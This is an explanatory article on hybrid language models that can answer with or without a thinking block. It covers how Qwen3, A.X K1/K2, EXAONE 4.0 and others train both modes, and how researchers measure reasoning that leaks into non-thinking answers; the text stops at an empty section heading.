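# Hybrid language models with thinking and non-thinking modes: one way of answering or two?

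## What a hybrid model is and what "two modes in one network" could mean

A hybrid model is a single language model that can answer a question either directly or after writing out a long stretch of reasoning. The user or developer picks one with a setting. Through 2024, anyone who wanted both had to switch between a chat model, such as GPT-4o, and a dedicated reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), called the model "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market". Two months later Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3, a hybrid model that anyone can download, so researchers outside the company can train it further and examine its internals.

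One network is cheaper to run than two, but when both modes share a network, it is unclear whether they are one way of answering or two. Suppose Qwen3 gets a problem right after reasoning at length and wrong when it answers directly. It may be answering the same way both times, with more text to work from in the first case. It may instead have learned two different ways of answering, stored in the same weights. Or both modes may draw on the same abilities, and training may have mostly added a way to switch between them.

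### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. The probabilities also depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Qwen3-8B has about 8.2 billion weights, and the largest Qwen3 has 235 billion. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, so if the two modes behave differently, the difference must come from the text the model is given. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that Qwen3's modes share all their weights and differ only in the prompt.

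A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes on the way to an answer. Models learn some of this skill from ordinary text during pretraining, the first and largest phase of training (36 trillion tokens for Qwen3). Developers then strengthen it in two ways, both of which were used for Qwen3. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example replies and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. For mathematics, the program can simply compare the final number with the known answer.

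The last term is the chat template, the format for turning a conversation into the single string of tokens that the network takes as input. It puts special markers where each turn begins and ends. Reasoning models have another pair of markers that open and close the thinking block, where the model reasons before its visible answer.

### One sum in each mode

Take the question "What is 17 × 24?" The replies below are made up, but the arrangement of the text is Qwen3's.

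| Setting | Text in front of the model when it starts to write | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | The question, then a marker that opens the model's turn | A marker that opens the thinking block; "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408. Wait, let me check. 24 × 10 is 240, 24 × 7 is 168. Yes, 408."; a marker that closes the block; then "17 × 24 = 408." |
| Non-thinking mode | The same, followed by a thinking block that is already closed and holds only a blank line | "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408." |
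| Immediate answer | The same as in non-thinking mode, with an instruction to give only the number | "408" |

Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows the few lines of code that let a developer turn thinking off. The template just inserts an empty thinking block, made up of an opening marker, a blank line and a closing marker, and the model continues as if it had already finished reasoning. Older reasoning models such as Qwen's QwQ always reasoned because their template inserted the opening marker every time.

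Users can also type a mode flag, /think or /no_think, into their message. Qwen (2025) trained the model on conversations containing several flags, in which the reply always used the mode set by the last one. Without a flag, Qwen3 defaults to thinking mode. After /no_think, the model writes an empty thinking block itself, as in its training examples. If the developer has turned thinking off instead, the template supplies the empty block, and Qwen warns that typed flags then have no effect.

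In non-thinking mode, the thinking block is empty, but the model can still work through a problem in the visible answer, as it does in the middle row of the table. *HYPERTHINK* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds this caveat to its definition of the mode. Qwen encouraged people to misread "non-thinking" as "without reasoning" when it described the mode at launch as "quick, near-instant responses". On problems from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, Zhu and colleagues measured non-thinking replies from Qwen3-8B that averaged about 2,700 tokens, or a few pages of working.

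The same thing happens in models not trained as hybrids. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled in the thinking block of a pure reasoning model with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to a step-by-step solution.

Requiring an immediate answer is much stricter than turning thinking mode off, because the model can't write out any working and must do all its computation inside the network. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests this condition on 43 benchmarks. Most comparisons between a hybrid model's two modes don't test it. When thinking mode scores higher on a benchmark, the comparison is usually between a long exploration followed by a worked solution and a worked solution alone.

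### The modes as a formula

A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible response to an input. For a hybrid model that means p(a | q, m), the probability of answer a given question q and mode m. In thinking mode the model first writes some reasoning text c and then answers with c in view. It could have written many different texts, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

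$$p(a \mid q, \text{thinking}) = \sum_c p(c \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, c)$$

Suppose nine in ten of the reasoning texts the model might write for 17 × 24 reach 408, and the model then answers 408 with probability 0.99. The rest contain a slip, and the model still answers 408 with probability 0.05. The chance of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.90. In practice the model draws one text and never computes the sum. The idea of treating the chain of thought as a hidden variable to sum over goes back at least to *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023).

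If the modes differ only in the amount of text, non-thinking mode is the same formula with c empty. Only one term is left:

$$p(a \mid q, \text{non-thinking}) = p(a \mid q, c = \varnothing)$$

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, warn against confusing this with the sum above. Even with identical weights, the two can give quite different probabilities for the same answer, because the sum averages over reasoning and the other includes none. So a gap in accuracy between the modes is no evidence of two policies, since a single policy would produce one too.

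The visible answer can be split further into worked steps s and a final result f. In non-thinking mode, the probability of a given result is then itself the sum of p(s | q, ∅) × p(f | q, ∅, s) over every sequence of steps s the model might write. If the model answers immediately, s is empty as well.

There is a catch, though. For Qwen3 with thinking turned off, the second formula is true by construction, since the empty block is literally the text in front of the model. A network could still respond to an empty block in one style and to a block with ten words in it in a completely different one. To say something that could turn out false, the formula needs the mode written in:

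$$p(a \mid q, m) = \sum_c p(c \mid q, m)\; p(a \mid q, c, m)$$

If there is one policy, the mode affects only which reasoning text the model writes, so m should drop out of the last factor once c is fixed. Non-thinking mode then puts all the probability on the empty reasoning text. If there are two policies, m stays in the last factor, and the same reasoning text leads to different answers depending on the mode.

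### Three readings

The best-known statement of the one-policy reading is in Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which describes the setting as "allowing the very same model to give itself more time", not as switching to "a different model with a separate strategy". The launch announcement presents this as a design philosophy, arguing that humans use one brain for quick replies and deep reflection, so reasoning should be integrated into a model rather than left to a separate one. In support, Anthropic mentions that prompts work similarly in both modes and that developers can set a thinking budget, a cap on the tokens in the thinking block, of up to 128,000.

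This is Anthropic's account of what it set out to build, and it doesn't measure the result. Anthropic also says, a little awkwardly for that account, that it left the thinking block out of its usual character training, so users should expect reasoning that sounds more detached than Claude's normal replies. This is a difference between two kinds of text and not strictly between two modes, since thinking mode also ends in a normal reply. But it does show that one set of weights can produce two recognisably different styles of writing.

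The two-policy reading starts from what developers want from each mode. Junyang Lin, who worked on Qwen3, argues in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that a good direct answer is brief and sticks to the requested format, while good reasoning uses more tokens and explores alternatives. He warns that a careless merge could leave the modes behaving like "two awkwardly stitched personalities", but does not claim that every hybrid model ends up this way. In a successful merge, he says, the model has a smooth range of effort between the two extremes.

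Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *Path-Lock Expert* that the modes blur because a standard model has to produce "two competing output behaviors" from the same weights. By blurring they mean reasoning leakage, where long or self-correcting reasoning appears in the visible answer in non-thinking mode. Both sides can claim this leakage as evidence. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) sums it up in a heading, "No-Think Mode is Still Thinking", and someone who believes in a single policy could agree with that.

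The switch reading comes from research on how reasoning models differ from the base models they are trained from. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) separate the mechanisms of reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking, from the heuristics for when to use them, and conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches the heuristics. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar consensus that this training can "expose" or "amplify" abilities the model already has from pretraining.

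Venhoff and colleagues compared a pretrained model with a reasoning model, not two modes of one model, so applying their conclusion to hybrid models takes an extra step. That step is natural, because a model that can learn when to backtrack can presumably learn to do so after one flag and not after another. A bigger worry is that their conclusion holds for models trained purely by reinforcement learning but mostly fails for models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, and Qwen3's training combined both methods.

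### Coexistence and competition

In a standard hybrid model, the flag sets the mode before the answer begins. Only that mode then runs, so the two modes can share a network without competing over the answer. The competition that Wang and colleagues describe happens earlier, during training, when examples of short answers and examples of long reasoning push the same weights in different directions.

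Some systems let the model choose whether to think. *AdaptThink* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a reasoning model when to think and when to skip it. The model can skip thinking by closing the thinking block with its first token. Even here, the model chooses first and then gives one kind of answer. At every step, any language model, with or without two modes, assigns some probability both to a token like "Wait" and to a token that begins the final answer.

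In a 2005 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a well-known theory of competing controllers in the brain. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex estimates an action's value by predicting its consequences, while the dorsolateral striatum relies on values stored from past experience. Both produce an estimate for the same choice, and the less uncertain one determines the action. A standard hybrid model doesn't produce two competing estimates or have a mechanism for choosing between them. Anthropic's comparison with a single brain therefore fits only in that both modes share one network.

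### What each reading predicts

**Interference.** If there is one policy, teaching a model to answer briefly should do little harm to its long reasoning, because both draw on the same skill at using whatever text is available. If there are two policies, each mode should perform worse than it would in a model of its own, and giving the modes separate weights should help. On the switch reading, the most likely failure is in mode control. The model might reason at length after /no_think, or stop reasoning after /think, while its underlying ability stays intact.

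**Transfer.** Suppose a developer trains only the non-thinking mode, and its accuracy rises. If the two modes are one policy, some of the gain should also appear in thinking mode. If they are two policies, the gain should mostly stay in non-thinking mode, perhaps at thinking mode's expense. Under the switch reading, non-thinking mode should improve by becoming more like thinking mode and stop improving at around thinking mode's level, since training only unlocks what the model could already do. Zhu and colleagues ask nearly the same question, whether the model learns new ways to solve problems or makes more use of reasoning that already exists in the other mode.

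As the thinking budget is lowered to zero, the reasoning text gets shorter until none is left. On the one-policy reading, the model's behaviour in thinking mode should gradually become its behaviour in non-thinking mode. On the two-policy reading, the two should still differ at a budget of zero, because cutting a model off in thinking mode is not the same as asking for the behaviour it learned for non-thinking mode. On the switch reading, either result is possible, depending on whether the cut also flips the switch.

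A budget of zero does not produce an empty block, which complicates this test. When Qwen3 reaches its budget, the software inserts a 24-token passage about the user's limited time and closes the block, and the model then answers. Ma and colleagues used a different sentence, and AdaptThink used an empty block. None of these contains any information about the problem, so on a strict one-policy reading the choice should make little difference. Qwen's *Quickstart* recommends budgets above 1,024 tokens, and the off setting for developers who want no thinking. This practical advice is consistent with any of the readings.

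**Internal activity.** While it processes text, a network produces activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Researchers can compare activations between modes, but a difference alone proves very little, because any change in the earlier text changes them, and an empty block is such a change. Zhu and colleagues make a fairer comparison by feeding the model identical answer tokens after each of the two prompts, so that only the prompt varies. The useful evidence is then the size of the difference and the effect of altering it. If the modes share one policy, the same parts of the network should be at work in both, and the differences should shrink as the reasoning texts become more alike. If there are two policies, large parts of the network should matter for one mode and hardly at all for the other. If there is a switch, only a few components should respond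 to the flag or the empty block, and changing only those should turn one mode into the other with its abilities intact.

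## How developers train both modes into one model

Developers' technical reports give the first evidence on whether training in one mode interferes with the other or carries over to it, because they record what each mode trained on and sometimes how scores changed. Qwen has published the fullest account. It put its two largest general-purpose models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B, through four stages of training after pretraining. The first two stages made each a pure reasoning model, and the last two added a non-thinking mode and a wider range of skills.

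### Qwen3's four stages

Qwen started with a set of worked examples to teach the model what long reasoning looks like. The questions came from mathematics, code, logic and science, and each had a known answer or a set of tests for checking code. Qwen threw out any question that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer correctly without a chain of thought. Qwen's earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote candidate solutions, and Qwen removed those that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. Qwen used few examples and few training steps at this stage to avoid locking in the model's habits before reinforcement learning began.

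Qwen next used reinforcement learning to train reasoning on only 3,995 problems, chosen to be as hard as possible while still learnable. Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

Qwen adds the non-thinking mode in the third stage, thinking mode fusion, through supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. To protect the model's reasoning during this extra training, Qwen made the thinking examples by having the reasoning model write new answers to the questions from the first stage and keeping the good ones. Training a model on its own unfiltered replies doesn't change it on average, because it already produces those replies with the same probabilities. Removing the bad replies pushes it slightly towards accuracy. The thinking examples therefore mostly preserve how the model already reasons, and most of the pressure to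 change comes from the non-thinking examples.

The non-thinking examples cover a much wider range of tasks, including coding, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing, question answering, role-play and multilingual tasks. Qwen assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists and included extra translation tasks to help with less common languages. Qwen does not give the ratio of thinking to non-thinking examples.

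The model also learns its mode flags during fusion. Qwen put them in the user's message or in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and left them out of some thinking examples to make thinking the default. To teach the model to follow the last flag, Qwen placed several flags at random in longer conversations. The empty thinking block in non-thinking examples gave replies in both modes the same format. Qwen also noticed that the fused model could answer from reasoning that was cut off partway, although Qwen hadn't trained it to do this.

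The last stage, general reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions, using software tools and giving helpful answers to open-ended questions. Fixed rules scored some replies, and other models scored the rest, with or without a reference answer. This stage also rewarded the model for obeying the mode flags, which Qwen had already trained it to do by example during fusion.

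### What changed at each stage

Qwen tested Qwen3-32B after reasoning reinforcement learning, after fusion and after general reinforcement learning, and the table gives some of the scores. AIME'24 covers contest mathematics, LiveCodeBench covers programming, and GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science. IFEval measures whether replies follow explicit instructions, such as those about format. Qwen's own tests are LengthCtrl, which requires creative writing of a given length, and CounterFactQA, which measures whether the model notices false premises in questions.

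| Test | Before fusion, thinking | After fusion, thinking | After fusion, non-thinking | After general RL, thinking | After general RL, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 50.4 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
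| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 |

In thinking mode, the model got slightly worse at contest mathematics and programming. Its total drop of 2.4 points on AIME'24 is equivalent to less than one of the test's 30 problems, and Qwen gives no margin of error. Still, Qwen treats the decline as real and accepted it in exchange for a more versatile model.

The loss could come from two policies competing for the same weights, or from training a specialist in hard problems on general tasks, which might lower its scores as much even without a second mode. Qwen suspects the general tasks. Fusion introduced them together with the non-thinking mode, so the scores don't show which caused the loss. During general reinforcement learning, when the second mode was already in place, the model lost 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench, more than the 1.2 points it lost during fusion. This is only weak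 evidence for Qwen's guess, because that stage trained both modes and may have made them compete further. A proper test would train the reasoning model on the same general tasks with thinking replies only and check whether it lost as much.

Models often lose some skills while gaining others in a training stage. The Chinese company Z.ai ends the training of its GLM-5 model with distillation across stages, and *GLM-5* (2026) credits this step with limiting such losses. *EXAONE 4.0* (2025), from the South Korean laboratory LG AI Research, reports that its hybrid model got worse at other kinds of task after reinforcement learning on reasoning began. The model had already learned both modes by then, so narrow training is a simpler explanation than the addition of a mode. Similarly, broad training could have weakened a narrow skill in Qwen3.

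The thinking-mode gains in Qwen's table most likely arose because the model learned to follow instructions better in non-thinking mode and then did so in thinking mode too. During fusion, its thinking-mode score rose by 5.4 points on IFEval, 8.0 on LengthCtrl and 10.9 on CounterFactQA, and after fusion it scored 78.4 on IFEval in both modes. Its thinking examples were mostly its own answers to questions in mathematics, code, logic and science. The material on following instructions was in the non-thinking examples, though some of the long conversations with mixed flags may have contained thinking replies on general topics.

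This transfer fits the one-policy and switch readings but is harder to explain under a strict two-policy reading. The transfer was incomplete, however, as the fused model scored 84.9 on LengthCtrl without thinking and only 70.6 with it. The gap was almost as wide after general reinforcement learning.

Qwen also measured how well the model obeys its flags, using conversations with /think and /no_think inserted at random. The model scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after general reinforcement learning, which cut failures from about one in nine to one in ninety. Over the same stage, its AIME'24 score fell by 0.5 points in thinking mode and rose by 2.5 in non-thinking mode. This fits the switch reading, because the model became far better at choosing the right mode while its mathematical ability in each mode hardly changed.

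### How smaller models copy both modes

The smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, learned both modes by distillation instead of going through these four stages. So did a 30-billion-weight model that uses only part of its network for each token. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", which here was a larger Qwen3 model.

Qwen did this in two steps. First, the teachers answered questions in both modes, and the students trained on the answers. This gave the students basic reasoning skills and some ability to switch between modes. Next, the students wrote their own replies in either mode, and training moved their probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. If a student in non-thinking mode gives "Wait" a probability of 10 percent at some point in its reply, and the teacher gives it 1 percent, training makes the student less likely to write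 "Wait" there. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it may get only one score for the whole reply.

Qwen compared this second step, distillation, with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same partly trained 8-billion-weight model and using only mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME'24 score from 55.0 to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while distillation raised it from 55.0 to 74.4 in 1,800. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0 percent after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3 percent after distillation. Qwen presents this as a sign that distillation widens what the student can do, though the difference is one problem in a 30-problem contest.

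Zhu and colleagues measured the long non-thinking replies on Qwen3-8B, which is one of these students. It learned both modes by copying a larger model, so any confusion between them could come from the teacher, from imperfect copying, or from having to fit both modes into fewer weights. Confusion from any of these sources would not be direct evidence about fusion.

Distillation can also carry behaviour from one mode into the other. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a model with thinking off (the student) learns to match a copy of itself (the teacher) that has thinking on and can see a reference solution. They found that the teacher's thinking-mode behaviour contributed much more to the reported gains than the solution did. If a developer wants to keep the modes distinct, the teacher and student need to be in the same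 mode.

Other developers have adopted Qwen's arrangement. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model for Italian and English whose training data includes replies written by Qwen3-32B. Like Qwen3, the model keeps an empty thinking block when reasoning is off. It also has a "turbo" setting between the two modes, for short reasoning. The developers made separate training examples for this setting rather than relying on the model to generalize from the other two.

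### Averaging two models

SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, built its 519-billion-weight model A.X K1 by a very different route. As *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) explains, the company took one pretrained model and fine-tuned two copies of it independently. One copy trained on 4.6 million reasoning examples and the other on 2.9 million ordinary instructions with direct replies. SK Telecom then averaged the two sets of weights, number by number:

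$$\theta_{\text{init}} = 0.8\,\theta_{\text{think}} + 0.2\,\theta_{\text{non-think}}$$

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the reasoning model and 0.40 in the instruction model, it becomes 0.48 in the merged one. The company and KRAFTON AI together chose 0.8 as the reasoning model's share because it gave a good balance between avoiding confusion and keeping quality high. They favoured the reasoning model so that the merged model would keep its ability to solve complex problems.

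Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. Averaging usually fails when the two networks began from different random weights, but it tends to work when they began from the same pretrained model and their weights have changed little since. SK Telecom reports that the merged model performed reasonably well before any further training. Evidently, training one copy to reason at length and the other to answer directly had not made their weights incompatible.

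That counts against a strong form of the two-policy reading, in which each mode needs mechanisms that the other would destroy. It doesn't show that the modes are one policy, since developers also average models fine-tuned for unrelated tasks. SK Telecom also trained the merged model further, so the average only had to be a good starting point.

The merged model mainly had trouble controlling its modes. It could write long reasoning in non-thinking mode, and it sometimes garbled the markers of the thinking block or failed to close it. Each parent model had been trained on only one mode, so neither had learned to choose between them, and averaging the two could not add that ability.

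To fix this, SK Telecom fine-tuned the merged model on questions with two replies each, one with reasoning and one without. It then used reinforcement learning on instruction-following tasks, presenting each instruction once in each mode. The model earned 1 point for a correct reply and lost 1 point for an incorrect one. It lost a further point if it misused the thinking markers.

In thinking mode, the finished model scored 89.8 on the 2025 AIME, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 (88.4) and GLM-4.6 (86.0). In non-thinking mode, it trailed both on every published test of knowledge and code, and led on only one of two instruction-following tests. SK Telecom attributes this to its smaller computing budget. Favouring the reasoning model may also have hurt the non-thinking mode, but the published comparisons leave out the two parent models, whose scores would help show whether it did.

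### Training both modes together

Other developers fine-tune one model on both kinds of example from the start. LG AI Research did this for EXAONE 4.0, which comes in versions with 32 billion and 1.2 billion weights. LG's main difficulty was balancing the modes. *EXAONE 4.0* reports that when reasoning examples made up too much of the data, the model tended to reason even with reasoning turned off. After comparing mixtures, LG settled on 1.5 tokens of reasoning data for every token of non-reasoning data.

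SK Telecom ran into the same problem when it built A.X K2, the successor to A.X K1. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that thinking replies are much longer, so they can dominate training and lead the model to think when told not to. Yet the company used about 13 tokens of thinking data for every non-thinking token, nearly nine times LG's ratio. It dropped the averaging step, trained a single model on both modes, and reports that the model switched reliably.

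SK Telecom attributes this to pairing the same question with a reply in each mode. LG's reasoning examples were mostly mathematics and code, while its non-reasoning examples covered a broad range of tasks. With data like that, a model can often predict from the topic whether it should reason, so it has less need to learn what the mode setting means. When the same question appears with both kinds of reply, the topic no longer predicts the mode, so the model has to rely on the setting.

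The pairing in A.X K2's data can't be complete, though, because SK Telecom used about 6.7 million thinking examples and 2.4 million non-thinking ones. Unless many questions had several thinking replies, most of the thinking examples had no non-thinking counterpart. Thinking examples outnumbered non-thinking ones by less than three to one, but the ratio in tokens was 13 to 1 because the average thinking example was more than four times as long. During reinforcement learning, the company used the two modes about equally often.

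If SK Telecom is right, some of the apparent competition between the modes comes from the model failing to select the right one, which would favour the switch reading. But A.X K2 has 688 billion weights and differs from EXAONE 4.0 in almost every other respect, so comparing the two ratios is a poor test of pairing.

The order of training can matter as much as the mixture. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares recipes for training a model to reason in a language with little training data. One recipe trained the model on roughly equal numbers of reasoning and non-reasoning examples in a single pass. When told to think, that model left its thinking block empty on 23.6 percent of questions. Another recipe trained the model on the reasoning examples first and then on the mixture, and the figure fell to between 0 and 1.3 percent.

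The model skipped its reasoning when it should have written some, which is the reverse of LG's problem. The experiment is better evidence than a comparison between two companies' models, because both recipes used the same data. Qwen also built the reasoning first and added direct answers later, and the experiment suggests that this order helps protect the thinking mode. However, it trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model, so the result may not hold when a developer trains the whole network.

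### Specialists first, then one hybrid

Z.ai made GLM-4.5 by training it on the outputs of several models, whereas SK Telecom had combined models' weights. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), the company first trained three specialist models, with separate weights, for reasoning, tool use, and general chat. It then collected millions of their replies, filtered them, and trained the base model on the result. Some replies included full reasoning and others included none, so the model learned both modes.

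Z.ai included replies without reasoning because long thinking is unnecessary in some areas, such as small talk. This partly ties the mode to the topic, an association SK Telecom tried to break with its pairs. That can be a sensible choice for a developer, but it makes the finished model harder to interpret, because a difference between the modes may partly reflect the kinds of questions used to train each one.

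Z.ai also found that training on shorter replies can damage long reasoning. It compared two reinforcement learning runs on a smaller experimental model that could already write replies of up to 64,000 tokens. One run allowed replies of that length throughout, while the other started with a lower limit and raised it in steps. Under the lower limit, the model's replies became shorter and its performance dropped, and it never fully recovered after the limit went up. This result seems to count against the one-policy reading, on which learning to be brief should do little harm. But the model had no flag to indicate when to be brief, so it may have learned to be brief everywhere. A hybrid model has such a flag, so the harm might not carry over.

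### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic has published much less about how it trained the first well-known hybrid. Its post on extended thinking describes no training stages, gives no ratio of reasoning to ordinary data, and reports no scores from before the two modes were combined. The post also doesn't say whether Anthropic started from a reasoning model, as Qwen did, or trained both modes side by side. Readers therefore can't check the claim that both modes are "the very same model" against a training recipe.

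The only detail Anthropic gives, as mentioned earlier, is that its standard character training did not cover the thinking block. Anthropic wanted the model to have "maximum leeway" to think whatever it needed to reach an answer. The company warns that some of this thinking can be incorrect, misleading or half-baked.

LG made a similar choice for EXAONE 4.0. In the last part of training, LG taught the model which of two replies people would prefer, and it judged replies in reasoning mode only by their final answer. Both companies therefore shaped the visible answer and largely did not train the style of the reasoning. In the previous section's notation, this training acts directly on p(a | q, c, m), the probability of an answer given the reasoning, and only indirectly on p(c | q, m), the probability of the reasoning itself. If the visible answers in both modes receive the same treatment, they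 should become similar in style even if the thinking block sounds quite different. The contrast between Claude's detached reasoning and its warmer replies therefore reflects what Anthropic chose to train, and is weak evidence for two policies.

### The missing single-mode models

To measure how much worse each mode gets when both are trained into one model, a developer would need three models trained from the same base on comparable data: a hybrid, one that always thinks before answering, and one that always answers directly. Developers rarely publish all three.

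For thinking, Qwen comes closest to comparing a hybrid with a single-mode model, because it tested Qwen3-32B before fusion, the training stage that added the non-thinking mode. But the earlier version had also had less training. For direct answers, Qwen's report has no comparable model from the same base, so it compares the non-thinking mode with older or outside models. On AIME'24, Qwen3-32B scored 31.0 without thinking, against 18.9 for the older and larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In thinking mode it scored 81.4, against 79.5 for QwQ-32B. These results show that the new model improves on the previous generation, but not whether two separate Qwen3 models would have been better still. That question became more pressing when Qwen later went back to releasing separate thinking and non-thinking models.

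LG's comparison has a similar weakness. Its 1.2-billion-weight hybrid scored 45.2 on the 2025 AIME in reasoning mode, slightly below the 47.9 of EXAONE Deep, an earlier reasoning-only model. But EXAONE Deep has twice as many weights, which alone could explain the gap, and it was trained on different data.

The software company JetBrains trained a closely matched pair of models for Mellum 2, but no matching hybrid. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a thinking version and a direct version that started from the same checkpoint and the same data mixture. Their training examples still differed, because JetBrains removed the reasoning from the direct version's data and left conversations without any reasoning out of the thinking version's data.

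Outside researchers have started to fill the gap. Wang and colleagues, for example, compared a hybrid's non-thinking mode with a model trained only to follow instructions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also includes a version trained only on the reasoning examples. It had the highest average accuracy of the three recipes, at 73.6, and never left its thinking block empty when told to think. This is weak evidence that adding a non-thinking mode makes the thinking mode worse, at least when a developer trains only an adapter. The experiment had no version trained only on direct answers, so it did not test whether the non-thinking mode also gets worse when the two are combined.

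## Controlled experiments on keeping the modes apart

A group centred on Case Western Reserve University has trained a hybrid model and both of the single-mode models needed for comparison. Their paper, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, appeared in October 2025 and has since been revised. In April 2026, much of the same group introduced Path-Lock Expert, a network in which each mode has some weights of its own. Both projects try to reduce reasoning leakage, so their results depend on how the group detects it.

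### Measuring reasoning leakage

By mid-2025, the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had already described reasoning models that went back to reasoning after an instruction to skip it. To measure how much reasoning leaked into non-thinking answers, the Case Western group counted the tokens in each answer and the reflective words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which usually mark a point where the model rechecks or revises what it has written.

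The group compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. The table gives results for AIME'24 and for MATH500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems.

| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Reflective words in all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.94 | 703 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 82.90 | 958 | 646 |
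| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 92.82 | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| AIME'24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.67 | 1,729 | 0 |
| AIME'24 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 24.00 | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME'24 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.33 | 11,395 | 12,184 |

Turning thinking off shortens Qwen3-8B's answers by 64 percent on AIME'24 and 78 percent on MATH500. But its non-thinking answers are still longer than the older model's and contain reflective words, which the older model never used. The pattern was the same on GPQA-Diamond.

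The totals make the leak look bigger than it is because they appear to cover ten answers to each problem, judging by the per-answer averages in the Path-Lock paper. On MATH500, non-thinking mode produced about one reflective word per eight answers, compared with almost 17 per answer in thinking mode. The AIME'24 count is uncertain. The paper's text gives 646, which is the MATH500 total, while its table gives 184, and a separate run had only 24.

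To check that reflective words indicate real reasoning, the group had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge answers from three sizes of Qwen3. The judge found reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100 percent of non-thinking answers. The group treats this as support for counting reflective words, but the judge must have been responding to something else in most answers. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B's non-thinking answers averaged 0.08 reflective words, so at most 8 in 100 contained one, yet the judge found reasoning in every answer. It was presumably responding to ordinary worked steps, though it found no reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to MATH500, which averaged 703 tokens and almost certainly included worked steps too.

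Other researchers define leakage differently. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, counts any phrase that narrates the model's process as leakage, including "let me check" and "let us analyze step by step". Many textbook solutions would count by that standard. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) go by content instead, and count an answer if the text around the final result contains at least one step of inference, however short, such as a calculation. They used GPT-5.5 as the judge, and its verdicts agreed with those of five human annotators 98.8 percent of the time on average.

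Zhu and colleagues need neither a word list nor an outside judge. They take a reply y and ask how probable the original model finds each of its tokens after the thinking prompt and after the non-thinking prompt. The reply's score is the average of the log ratios:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \frac{p(y_t \mid \text{thinking prompt},\, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid \text{non-thinking prompt},\, y_{<t})}$$

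Here |y| is the number of tokens in the reply, and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part before token t. If a token has a probability of 0.30 after the thinking prompt and 0.10 after the non-thinking prompt, it contributes log 3, or about 1.1. Zhu and colleagues then report how often a reply scores higher than one of the model's original non-thinking replies. The original replies get 50 percent by construction, and text from the model's thinking blocks gets 100 percent. This measure can detect a leak even in a reply that never uses the word "wait".

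### Three models from one starting point

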